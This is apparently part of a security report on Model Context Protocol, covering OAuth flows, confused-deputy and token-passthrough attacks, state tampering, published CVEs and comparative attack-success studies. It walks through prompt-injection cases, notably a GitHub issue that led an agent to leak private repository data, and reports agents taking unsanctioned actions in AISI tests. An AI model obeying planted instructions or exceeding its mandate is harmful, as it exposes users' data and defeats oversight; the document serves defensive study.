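| Host to server | None, because the tool's code runs inside the application | An access token for the server, if the server requires one |
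| Tool's code to the service behind it | The application's key, or a token from the user | A separate key or token that the server holds |

The server's operator now chooses the credential that reaches the service, and the assistant's developer may not know what that credential allows. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, a local server on the stdio transport should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings a process receives when it starts.

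### How an access token works

Without a system like OAuth, an application may have to ask for someone's password to read their files on another service, and that password gives access to the whole account. With OAuth, the user logs in at an authorization server, which gives the application an access token instead. The token is a string that the application attaches to its requests. It carries limited permissions, called scopes, and can expire. It can also specify its audience, the server it is meant for. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them.

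Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process for the 2026-07-28 revision. When the assistant first connects to a repository server that requires a login, it goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and creates a one-time secret.
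3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request includes a scrambled form of the secret and the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
4. The user approves, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server checks that the token is valid and meant for this server.

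The secret protects the code on its way through the browser. An attacker who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the secret.

SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported before the release that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1, the version of OAuth that MCP uses. But the final text makes authorization optional and says only that servers which support it over web requests SHOULD follow these rules. Optional authorization is reasonable for a server that publishes weather forecasts, but it means users can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling.

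The revision also recommends that clients ask only for the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope. The client is then supposed to request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs elsewhere. An assistant that starts by reading repositories and later edits one can therefore end up with a token that allows both. An attacker who later succeeds with a prompt injection can use both permissions if the token or its replacement still works.

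An MCP host may use a different authorization server for each MCP server, and one of those authorization servers may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server tricks the client into sending it an authorization code that an honest server issued. The revision requires the client to record which authorization server it chose and compare that record with the name in the reply. Authorization servers SHOULD include their name but don't have to. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

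### Confused deputies in proxy servers

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. The other company knows the proxy as one application with one fixed ID, while the proxy lets any MCP client register with it automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

1. The user connects an honest client through the proxy and approves access at the other company, which stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
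2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker gets the user to click a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The other company recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the approval screen.
5. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that works on the proxy.

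The attacker can now act as the user on the other company's service. The proxy is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, because it has the user's permission but doesn't track which client that permission was for.

The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately before it passes the login on, as the official guidance requires. The approval page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the tokens. The 2026-07-28 revision deprecates automatic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

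The attack works without prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction wouldn't prevent it. An ordinary function-calling application that connects directly to the service isn't vulnerable to it, because a stranger can't register another client behind the application's ID. A developer could build a similar proxy without MCP, but with MCP, developers have a reason to build one that accepts clients from anywhere.

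### Tokens that a server passes on

In token passthrough, the repository server accepts a token that the code-hosting service issued for some other purpose and forwards it to the service unchanged. The server's developer might do this to avoid managing a second set of tokens.

The shortcut works, but it defeats checks at both the server and the service. The server can't identify which client is calling, and the service's logs may name the wrong source. The service may also rely on the server to have checked the token. If the server hasn't, someone with a stolen token can fetch data through it and hide where the request came from.

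Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that, under the 2026-07-28 revision, a server MUST reject any token not meant for it and MUST NOT forward the client's token. To call another service that uses OAuth, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.

Checking the audience also limits what a hostile server can do with the tokens it receives. If a user connects a malicious calendar server, its operator gets a working token with every request. The operator could try that token on the repository server, which should reject it because the token names the calendar server as its audience. This works only if the authorization server supports audiences and developers write the check. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says many developers still leave out both the check and the client's request for a particular audience.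 MCP has required that request since its revision of 18 June 2025.

Under these rules, the repository server still needs a credential for the code-hosting service that represents this user, but it can't forward the one it has. One solution is an on-behalf-of exchange, in which the server trades the user's token for a new one that names the same user but works only at the next service. According to TianPan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request to support this in MCP was still open in May 2026, and companies were improvising workarounds. The easy workaround is to use one powerful key for all users. This complies with the ban on passthrough but brings back the problem of the assistant's own key, now on a server run by someone else.

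### The GitHub case

All of these checks can succeed while the agent leaks private data. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May 2025, demonstrates this with the official MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, which contained a simple game, and several private ones. GitHub lets anyone file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The attack then took four steps:

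1. The attacker filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for an agent.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and fetched data from the private repositories.
4. The agent put the data into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

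The pull request revealed the name of a private project, along with the demonstration user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The agent could reach the private repositories because the server worked on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attack exploited no bug in the server's code. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes the exposed group as developers whose GitHub token gives access to both their public and private repositories. The attacker had permission only to file an issue, but the user could read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the agent used both permissions for the attacker. The agent's requests passed GitHub's checks because the user had those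 permissions. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak even if the model were fully compromised.

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, attributes the danger to a combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out. MCP isn't part of that combination, so a function-calling tool with the same token would create the same danger.

The permissions problem is the same for any agent using the server, but whether an agent follows the planted text depends on its model. Invariant Labs claims that the vulnerability affects any agent, whatever the model, but it demonstrated the attack on only one model and gave no success rate. Newer models follow such instructions less often.

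An agent can also exceed its mandate without an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that AISI had not specifically told them to stay off the open internet, had switched off safeguards against malicious cyber activity, and knew of no real-world harm. The rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary products. But authorization has the same limit in those products, because a token records what an agent may do, not what the user wanted done. If a user asks for a summary of the open bugs and the agent decides to close them, the server will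 accept the calls if the agent's token permits editing issues.

### State that the client carries

Whether a server should carry out a call can also depend on what happened earlier in the task. In a multi-round-trip request under the 2026-07-28 revision, the server can send a string called `requestState` with its question, and the client returns the string unchanged with the answer. The string can contain everything the server needs to resume. An application with built-in tools can keep this information in its own memory, but a remote server that uses `requestState` sends it to a client it doesn't control.

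Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, shows how a dishonest client could fake a user's confirmation. In the example, a server needs the user's confirmation before it deletes three files. Its state lists the files and records that the operation is at step 1. The client changes the step to 2 and swaps in a different file. If the server accepts the altered state without checking it, it deletes that file as though the user had already agreed.

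Skipping the question gives the client little extra power, because the client also delivers the user's answer and could have returned a false "yes". Liu (2026) acknowledges in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* that even a perfect check on the state can't prove that a person approved anything. Tampering does more damage when the state records something the client could not have produced itself, such as a note in the bank example that the customer has entered the correct verification code.

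Model Context Protocol tells servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input. The more specific rules vary in strength:

| Protection | Status in the 2026-07-28 revision | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | MUST, if the state affects authorization, access to resources or business logic | A client edits the state |
| Binding to the user | SHOULD | One user presents another user's state |
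| Binding to the original request | SHOULD | A client attaches the state to a different call |
| Short expiry | SHOULD | A client uses the state long after the situation has changed |
| Single use | MUST, but only where using the state twice would be wrong | A client repeats a payment or redemption |

To protect the state's integrity, the server can add a code that it computes from the state and a secret key. If anyone changes the state, the code no longer matches. The server may skip this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request. The code doesn't hide the contents, so Körbächer advises encrypting anything sensitive, though the rules for request state don't require it.

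Integrity protection doesn't stop a host from reusing genuine state for a different request. Suppose the bank's server protects its note about the verification code from tampering but doesn't tie the note to a particular transfer. The customer verifies a $6,000 payment to a landlord, and a compromised host attaches the same note to an $8,000 payment to a thief. The note is unaltered, so the integrity check passes. The server has met the specification's integrity requirement, and tying the state to the user and the request is only recommended. A bank should treat that recommendation as mandatory.

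Single use is harder to enforce, because the server has to keep a record of the strings it has already accepted. If the service runs on many machines, they all need access to that record. The service therefore needs some of the shared storage that the revision had made unnecessary, though only for operations such as payments.

Liu built two systems that enforce these protections and other permission checks, and tested them with scripted requests. Both blocked all 18 attacks, including replayed state and state transferred to another caller, and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu designed the systems and chose the attacks, so the results show that developers can implement the rules but not how many do. The single-use check also worked only within one running process, so the tests did not cover the difficulty a large service would face.

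#### Handles in the conversation

Handles, the identifiers that the model passes back in later calls, make some state easier to steal. Backslash Security points out that under earlier revisions, the session ID travelled in a web header that the model never saw. But a handle is in the model's context, so a prompt injection could get the model to reveal it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) concludes that a handle obtained this way is a valid credential.

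That is true only of a server that accepts a handle as proof of identity, which the official guidance forbids. Servers SHOULD also tie each handle to the user named by the verified token. If the bank does this, a thief with a customer's handle still needs the customer's token. A server that requires no login has no user to tie the handle to, so it can only make its handles hard to guess and let them expire. Neither measure protects a handle the model has already leaked.

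### Akamai's warnings

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, researchers at the web-security company Akamai, described new risks they saw in the revision. They worked from the release candidate in June 2026, a month before the revision's release, and the final text addresses some of their warnings better than others.

**Altered state.** The researchers warn that an attacker could change a returned state or guess a tracking ID and take over another user's task. The final text requires integrity protection wherever a change to the state could affect access or business logic. SiliconANGLE reports that Akamai objects to the lack of a standard method in the specification. The specification gives two common techniques as examples and leaves the choice to the developer. Compatibility doesn't require a shared format, since only the operator's own servers read the string, but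 developers who invent their own protection may get it wrong.

**Hostile metadata.** The client attaches an unsigned `_meta` field to each request. Zavodchik and colleagues imagine a client that uses it to claim to be an authenticated administrator. This works only if the server takes permissions from the field, which is the same mistake as a website trusting a hidden field in a form. Liu reads the specification as treating the client's description of itself as optional information, not an authenticated identity.

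**Mismatched headers.** An attacker could get past a gateway that reads only the new web headers by naming a harmless tool in the header and `transfer_funds` in the body. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that the revision requires the server to compare the two and reject a mismatch, so the attack works only if the server skips this check. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* says a gateway can safely block a request based on the header alone, but should read the body before allowing a sensitive one. That is good advice even when the server checks for mismatches, because the header may not show the amount or the recipient.

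**Secrets in headers.** A tool's author can mark a parameter so that clients copy its value into a header, which helps a gateway route requests by customer or region. If the author marks a password or an account number, every proxy and logging system along the way may record it. Checking the header against the body doesn't catch this, because the two match. The danger comes from careless authors who expose their users' data to other people. A hostile server gains little, because it receives the arguments anyway. A host could check the input schema for such markings before calling the tool, but a user who sees only the tool's description would miss them.

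Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that the revision moves security decisions from the protocol to the people who build and run servers. This is partly right, because the protocol no longer provides sessions and developers must now design their own way of managing state. But developers already had to protect session IDs in earlier revisions, and the official guidance for the 2025-11-25 revision has a section on session hijacking.

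## Which software flaws do tool servers and clients add?

MCP servers and clients have the same kinds of bugs as other software, and an attacker can exploit many of them without deceiving a model. For example, a stranger can call an unprotected server directly, and a web page can sometimes send commands to a server on its visitor's computer. Other attacks still go through the model, but the harm depends on what the server's code does with the arguments in the tool call.

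### The published vulnerabilities

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, built a dataset from CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Their search for entries from January 2025 to February 2026 returned 119 results, but in 72 of these "MCP" meant something else, such as a part of the Linux kernel. After further checks they kept 24, of which 14 are rated Critical and seven High (87.5% together).

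In 18 cases, the software failed to check its input properly. Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build both. This table groups the list that He and colleagues published:

| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients | SDKs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's commands or code | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 |
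| DNS rebinding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unauthorised access | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the 13 client and SDK flaws listed by He and colleagues let an attacker run commands or code. This doesn't support their claim that such flaws mostly concern logins, configuration and the handling of server content. The list also doesn't strictly separate clients from servers. For example, it counts the code generator Orval as a client, although Orval's flaw was in the part that generates MCP servers.

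The dataset is small and contains only reported flaws, so the share of all MCP bugs that are severe may differ from 87.5%. It also omits at least two critical flaws that the paper cites: CVE-2025-49596 in the official MCP Inspector tool and CVE-2025-6514 in the connector mcp-remote.

The dates are a bigger problem because He and colleagues had only the year for 20 of the 24 entries, and their software recorded these as 1 January. They acknowledge that this explains the 14 entries in January 2025, but they treat the seven in January 2026 as a real burst. At least six of those seven must also have had only a year, so the data can't show whether disclosures are speeding up.

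### Commands and file paths

Three of the Critical entries are in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git. Before a December 2025 release, some of its tools passed the model's arguments directly to Git. If a value meant to name a branch looked like a command-line option, Git would treat it as one. According to He and colleagues, an attacker could use this to run commands with the server's permissions, which typically cover the developer's files and credentials.

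Besides passing each argument as plain data, without a shell, the server has to reject values that start with a dash or mark where the options end, because Git can treat such values as options.

Another of the three flaws was a path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to get outside the folder a program is restricted to. A user could restrict the server to one repository, but the server didn't properly check that the paths in later calls stayed inside it. In a path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a path that starts in the permitted repository can end in a different one. The server has to work out the final location before checking that it is inside the permitted folder. Looking for suspicious text in the path is less reliable, because the same location can be written in many ways.

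Both attacks usually work through the model. The Git server often runs locally and takes calls only from its own client, so an outsider has to use a prompt injection to get the model to pass the bad argument. A model that did not follow the injection would therefore protect even a user who had never updated the server.

Attackers can exploit the client flaws that He and colleagues describe without going through a model. Orval generates code from the description of a web API. Before version 7.18.0, it copied the description's summary text into the generated program without making it safe, so a crafted summary could run as code on the developer's computer. In the desktop host Dive, opening a malicious link could add the attacker's server to the user's configuration, because Dive didn't ask for enough confirmation.

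A client also has to parse whatever a server sends it. The security training firm 8kSec describes the flaw in mcp-remote, which lets clients reach remote servers, as an ordinary bug for this kind of code. A user could trigger it just by connecting to a hostile server.

### Web pages that reach local servers

Some local servers accept web requests instead of using the stdio transport. They listen on the user's own computer, and their developers may assume that only local programs can reach them. DNS rebinding breaks that assumption:

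1. The user opens a page on the attacker's website. The browser looks up the site's name and gets the address of the attacker's machine.
2. The attacker changes the record for that name, so that it now points to 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself.
3. The page sends another request to the same name, and the browser delivers it to the MCP server on the user's computer.
4. The browser thinks it is still talking to the attacker's site, so it lets the page read the reply.

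The page can now list the server's tools and call them. The user doesn't have to be running an agent at the time.

In this attack, the request still carries the name of the attacker's site, so a server that accepts only names it knows will reject it. MCP's TypeScript SDK had this protection switched off until version 1.24.0, so developers who built on it could be exposed without having written the faulty code themselves. Servers on the stdio transport aren't exposed, because they don't listen for web requests.

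Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had the same weakness. Before version 0.25.0, users could not restrict which host names the server accepted, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*. The new version added a setting for this, but the default still allows every name and only prints a warning, so that existing installations keep working. Users who update without changing the setting are still exposed. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-9739* records a related flaw, in which the server allowed any website to read its replies through a browser. It affected only connections using an older web transport from the 2024-11-05 revision.

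He and colleagues partly blame the specification, which they think left too many protections undefined. But according to Google's advisory, as Averlon reproduces it, MCP already had a warning before Google's fix that servers should check where requests come from.

### Servers that fetch any address

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't. On many cloud machines, these include a metadata service that gives credentials to any program on the machine that requests them.

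Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had fixed flaws of this kind in their MCP software: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws. In each case, the server built a web request from an address or path that the agent supplied, and didn't check where the request would actually go.

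Google's flaw was again in MCP Toolbox. The software checked its input, but NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that its web client didn't control redirects, which are replies that send a client to another address. A request could therefore start at a permitted address and end at a forbidden one. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10, assuming an attacker who needs neither a login nor any action by the user. Google's fix checks the address that a hostname resolves to and lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses.

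JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched web content. One checked the address against a list of permitted domains, and the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the code from an Amazon project that, according to Mohiuddin, never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making the same mistake. The five fixes fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and doesn't say how many servers didn't have it. Google's case also has a public advisory, while the details of the others come mostly from Mohiuddin. JPMorgan's flaw looks more like an oversight than a consequence of the protocol, since the same team got one of its two tools right.

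### What scans of servers found

Published flaws don't show how common such mistakes are, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers on the public internet. In four rounds in July 2026, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. Padilla then sent test inputs to 414 of them, excluding denial-of-service attacks, and reviewed the stronger signs of flaws by hand. This produced 68 vulnerability reports, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

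One of the public reports concerns a document-search tool that pasted the user's query into a database command. An input designed to match every record produced a much larger reply than a normal search, which is good evidence of SQL injection. Padilla didn't read or keep the documents.

The evidence for another finding is weaker. When Padilla asked a server to fetch the cloud metadata address, the reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for the comparison request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service, and by implication the credentials there. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but metadata services normally answer within milliseconds, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds could also mean that the connection failed.

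The paper's headline figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used fixed tokens or keys. In the round of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (about 23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. The sample of 414 is also skewed, because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first request with a login error, which would leave out most servers that protected everything with OAuth.

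Padilla also counted 687 tools that required no login and appeared, from their names and definitions, to run system commands. Some of them may run commands in a sandbox by design. But anyone who finds an unprotected tool that does run commands can use it without exploiting a software bug or injecting a prompt.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 had gone three days later. Padilla suggests that many were experiments or temporary deployments, which limits how long an attacker can use them but also makes it hard to warn their owners. Servers with the most severe ratings disappeared less often (nine of 41 over the same three days).

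These results don't cover local stdio servers, which a scan can't reach. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues is less limited in this way because it analysed source code. Padilla describes it as a static analysis of 1,899 open-source repositories, in which software searched the code for suspicious patterns without running it. The 5.5% figure for tool poisoning that Huang and colleagues cite also comes from this study. Static analysis can find dangerous code in a server that nobody has put online, but it can't show whether the server's operator requires a login. The two studies therefore can't be combined into a single rate of vulnerable servers.

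### The dispute over launch commands

With the stdio transport, the host starts a server by running a command. In MCP's Python SDK, a developer specifies the command like this:

```python
server_params = StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["calendar_server.py"]
)
```

The SDK runs the command and then tries to communicate with the program it started. If that program isn't an MCP server, the connection fails and the host gets an error, but the command has already run.

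In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the company says that the official SDKs in every supported language behave this way, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed a "shocking gap" (*Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*).

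Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, but left developers responsible for checking the commands. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, also called the behaviour intended. They mainly argued that a general standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run.

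Model Context Protocol's security policy similarly says that a malicious stdio server can run any code once someone starts it, and that the transport "is not a sandbox". This is hard to dispute, since the transport is meant to start programs. Whether starting a program this way creates a vulnerability depends on who can choose the program.

| Deployment | Who can set the command? | Example |
|---|---|---|
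| The developer writes the command into the application | Only the developer | The Python code above |
| The user configures a desktop host | The user, or an outsider who tricks the user or can edit a shared configuration file | Dive's malicious links; Cursor's CVE-2025-54136 |
| A coding agent can edit its own configuration | Anyone whose text can steer the model, if the host doesn't require proper approval | Windsurf |
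| A hosted platform lets customers configure servers | Any customer with an account | Letta |
| A web interface has no effective login | Anyone who can reach it | LangFlow |

Anthropic's reply works for a desktop host that shows the user each change, but not for Letta, a hosted platform for building agents. Although Letta's interface offered customers only web transports, OX Security found that its servers also accepted stdio configurations. The researchers altered a request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production machines. Asking the customer for permission gives no protection in such a case, because the customer is the attacker and the command runs on someone else's computer.

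LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, was even more exposed because any visitor could obtain a session token and use it to configure a stdio server. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, though it doesn't claim to have broken into all of them.

The attack on the code editor Windsurf did depend on deceiving the model. The victim copied a prompt from the attacker's website, and the site gave Windsurf hidden instructions. Windsurf then added a server to its own configuration file without showing the user the change, and the new command ran immediately. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim had to copy the prompt. Anthropic's argument relies on the user having a chance to approve the change, but this user never had one. OX Security also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says attacks on those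 need some action by the user.

OX Security wants the SDKs to accept only commands from a predefined list, or to require developers to set a flag that marks arbitrary commands as unsafe. Its test of Flowise, another tool for building agents, shows how a list can fail. Flowise removed special characters and permitted only certain commands, including `npx`. The researchers used one of the options of `npx` to run other commands, much as an attacker could slip an option past the Git server. Blocking that option wouldn't have solved the problem, because `npx` normally downloads and runs packages, which could include an attacker's.

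A list of complete commands with fixed arguments would be safer, but users couldn't add servers that the developer hadn't foreseen, and MCP exists largely to let them do that. The flag seems the better proposal. It would warn developers before they passed a customer's input to a function that runs it, though it wouldn't block an attack.

OX Security found serious flaws in particular products, and the SDKs could have done more to prevent them. Its claim that every developer who uses the SDKs inherits the vulnerability is too broad, because an outsider has nothing to change in an application that uses a fixed command. Download and installation counts don't show how many applications use a fixed command. The July 2026 revision of MCP keeps the stdio transport, so developers still have to decide how the command is set.

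### Installing a malicious server

An attacker who can't change the launch command may be able to change what it installs. Many local servers are packages in public registries such as npm, and a typical launch command downloads and runs the package. In an attack called typosquatting, the attacker can register a name that differs by one letter from a popular package's name and wait for someone to mistype the popular one.

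Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and sorted the ways a malicious server could reach users into four groups: typosquatting (34%), compromised dependencies (28%), misleading tutorials and documentation (23%), and poorly vetted marketplaces (15%). They don't explain how they chose or grouped the guides, and they didn't count actual attacks, so the percentages don't show which route attackers use most. The more useful finding is that most of the guides told readers to run unchecked code from GitHub. Someone who follows such a guide gets whatever is in the repository that day, which may not be what the guide's author tested.

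Registries don't reliably catch bad packages either. OX Security submitted a test package to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. A registry listing is therefore a poor sign of safety, although the test didn't measure how many real malicious servers the registries contain. The MCP project has a group working on the problem, and its subjects include typosquatting, unsigned packages, dependencies without a fixed version, and how a client can verify the program it starts.

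The best-known case is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark hadn't published the package. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a new version secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally, so a user who tested one of them would have found nothing wrong.

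The model called the right tool with the right recipient, and the server's code then added the extra address. Neither the tool's description nor the arguments of each call contained any sign of the theft, so reviewing them wouldn't have revealed it.

### Which of these flaws affect a developer's own functions?

He and colleagues point out that none of their six case studies needed a new attack technique. Most of the same mistakes can occur in an application that uses function calling without an MCP server.

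| Flaw | Can it occur in a developer's own function handlers? |
|---|---|
| Command injection, SQL injection and path traversal | Yes, in the same form |
| Server-side request forgery | Yes, if a function fetches an address that the model supplies |
| DNS rebinding | Only if the application also accepts web requests on the user's computer |
| A tool server without a login | There is no separate server to protect, but the application needs its own login |
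| A launch command that outsiders can set | Only if the application lets people configure programs for it to start |
| A client bug that a hostile server exploits | Yes, if a function parses replies from an outside service |
| A malicious package | Yes, if the developer installs one as a dependency |

With function calling, a developer who makes one of these mistakes endangers one application. A mistake in a popular MCP server or SDK can affect everyone who installs it, though a single fix can protect everyone who updates. The user of an MCP host may also choose packages personally, by copying a line from a guide, whereas a development team can pin the version of each dependency and review changes before a release.

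It is unknown whether MCP software has more of these flaws than function calling or other tool interfaces. He et al. suggest building a comparable dataset for those interfaces. A fair comparison would be difficult because companies often fix bugs in private function handlers without telling anyone, while a bug in a public MCP server is much more likely to get a CVE.

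## Is a shared protocol less safe than direct function calling?

Counts of published bugs can't show which design is safer, but two research teams have attacked both and measured how often the attacks worked. In July 2025, Gasmi and colleagues reported a higher overall attack success rate for function calling (73.5%) than for MCP (62.59%). In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot reported the opposite, with 26.4% for direct function calls and 52.8% for MCP.

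Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. Both teams found that MCP did worse when the attacker gave the model hostile text. Only Gasmi and colleagues also had the attacker tamper with the software around the model, and function calling did far worse than MCP against those attacks. Both experiments have serious flaws, though, and neither isolates the effect of the protocol.

### How the teams set up their tests

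| | Gasmi and colleagues | Maloyan and Namiot |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 3,250, with tools from finance and healthcare | 847, mostly adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Models | Seven, including o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Function-calling side | One build on Microsoft's Azure cloud and one on Amazon's AWS | Equivalent tools, called directly |
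| MCP side | A client and server with equivalent tools | Servers for files, Git, a database and Slack, plus one written for the test |
| Attacker | Injects text, intercepts and alters calls, adds tools | Controls one server, or plants text in data that servers fetch |
| Judge of success | DeepSeek-R1, checked against human experts on 300 cases | Not stated |

Gasmi and colleagues wrote attacks on each of the seven elements in their formula for the tool-use loop, from the system prompt to the final response. About 40% were simple attacks, which use one technique against one element. Another 30% were composed attacks, in which one technique sets up the next. For example, a prompt injection might switch off input validation before a malformed call arrives. The remaining 30% were chained attacks, which proceed through several stages of the loop. The team used default settings, ran each scenario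 three times and didn't tell the judge which design had produced a response.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed well with the human experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But it was also one of three models that helped write the attacks, so its scores may be biased in favor of its own work. Any such bias probably distorts the absolute rates more than the comparison, since the same judge scored both designs.

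Maloyan and Namiot adapted 312 scenarios from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, then wrote 137 new ones that used sampling or crossed from one server to another. They compared calling the benchmarks' tools through MCP servers with calling equivalent tools directly. They report using the same attack texts and prompting strategy in both setups, and they slowed the direct calls to match MCP's network delay. They give no confidence intervals.

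### The ranking depends on the mix of attacks

Gasmi and colleagues sort their attacks into two classes. Attacks on the model are prompt injections, whether direct or hidden in tool output. Attacks on the software include malformed data in calls, intercepted traffic and added tools.

| Attack class | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Attacks on the model | 59% | 68.28% |
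| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

The overall rates are almost exactly the plain averages of the two rows above them. They therefore give each class half the weight, whatever real attackers do. If a share w of the attacks targets the software, the expected success rates are:

Function calling: 87.98w + 59(1 − w)

MCP: 57w + 68.28(1 − w)

The two rates are equal when 40.26w = 9.28, so w is about 0.23. Function calling has the higher rate only if more than about 23% of the attacks target the software. If 10% did, the rates would be about 62% for function calling and 67% for MCP.

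This threshold depends on the function-calling build. With the same MCP rates, it is about 27% for the Azure build and 16% for the AWS build.

Nobody has measured the real mix of attacks, and it will differ between applications. But planting text is usually much easier than breaking into the software or the network. For an agent that constantly reads outside text, software attacks plausibly make up less than 23% of the total, which would make MCP the worse design on these figures.

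Maloyan and Namiot's attacks are nearly all of the text-planting kind:

| Attack type | Direct calls | MCP | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection through a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

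Setting w to zero in the formulas above most closely matches this mix, and function calling then also does better in Gasmi and colleagues' results, by about 9 points. So the shared protocol does worse on hostile text in both experiments, though by different amounts.

### Did both designs face the same attacker?

MCP's advantage in the July 2025 experiment comes entirely from its 31-point lead on software attacks. Gasmi and colleagues say they carried out each attack identically against both designs, but their explanation of the results contradicts this. The attacker could add a hostile tool in function calling by intercepting the application's requests to the model provider, but had to break into the server's infrastructure to do something similar in MCP.

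These are different levels of access. An MCP host also sends tool definitions to its model through function calling, so an attacker who can alter that traffic can add a tool in either design. Gasmi and colleagues' table of vulnerabilities partly reflects this by listing interception of the tool list as a "conditional" weakness of MCP that depends on the model provider. Part of the 31-point lead may therefore come from where the researchers placed the attacker.

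The test also makes MCP look safer by treating control of a server as something an attacker has to gain. The operator of a malicious server already has that control, so the experiment provides little evidence about the risk from such servers, which is the main reason to worry about third-party servers.

The 9-point gap in the other direction is also unreliable. Attacks on the model succeeded 55.42% of the time in the Azure build and 63% in the AWS build, a difference of 7.6 points, even though both builds use function calling. Gasmi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a system role in the Azure build, which removed one place to inject instructions. If a detail like that can change the rate this much, a similar one could easily explain the 9-point gap between function calling and MCP.

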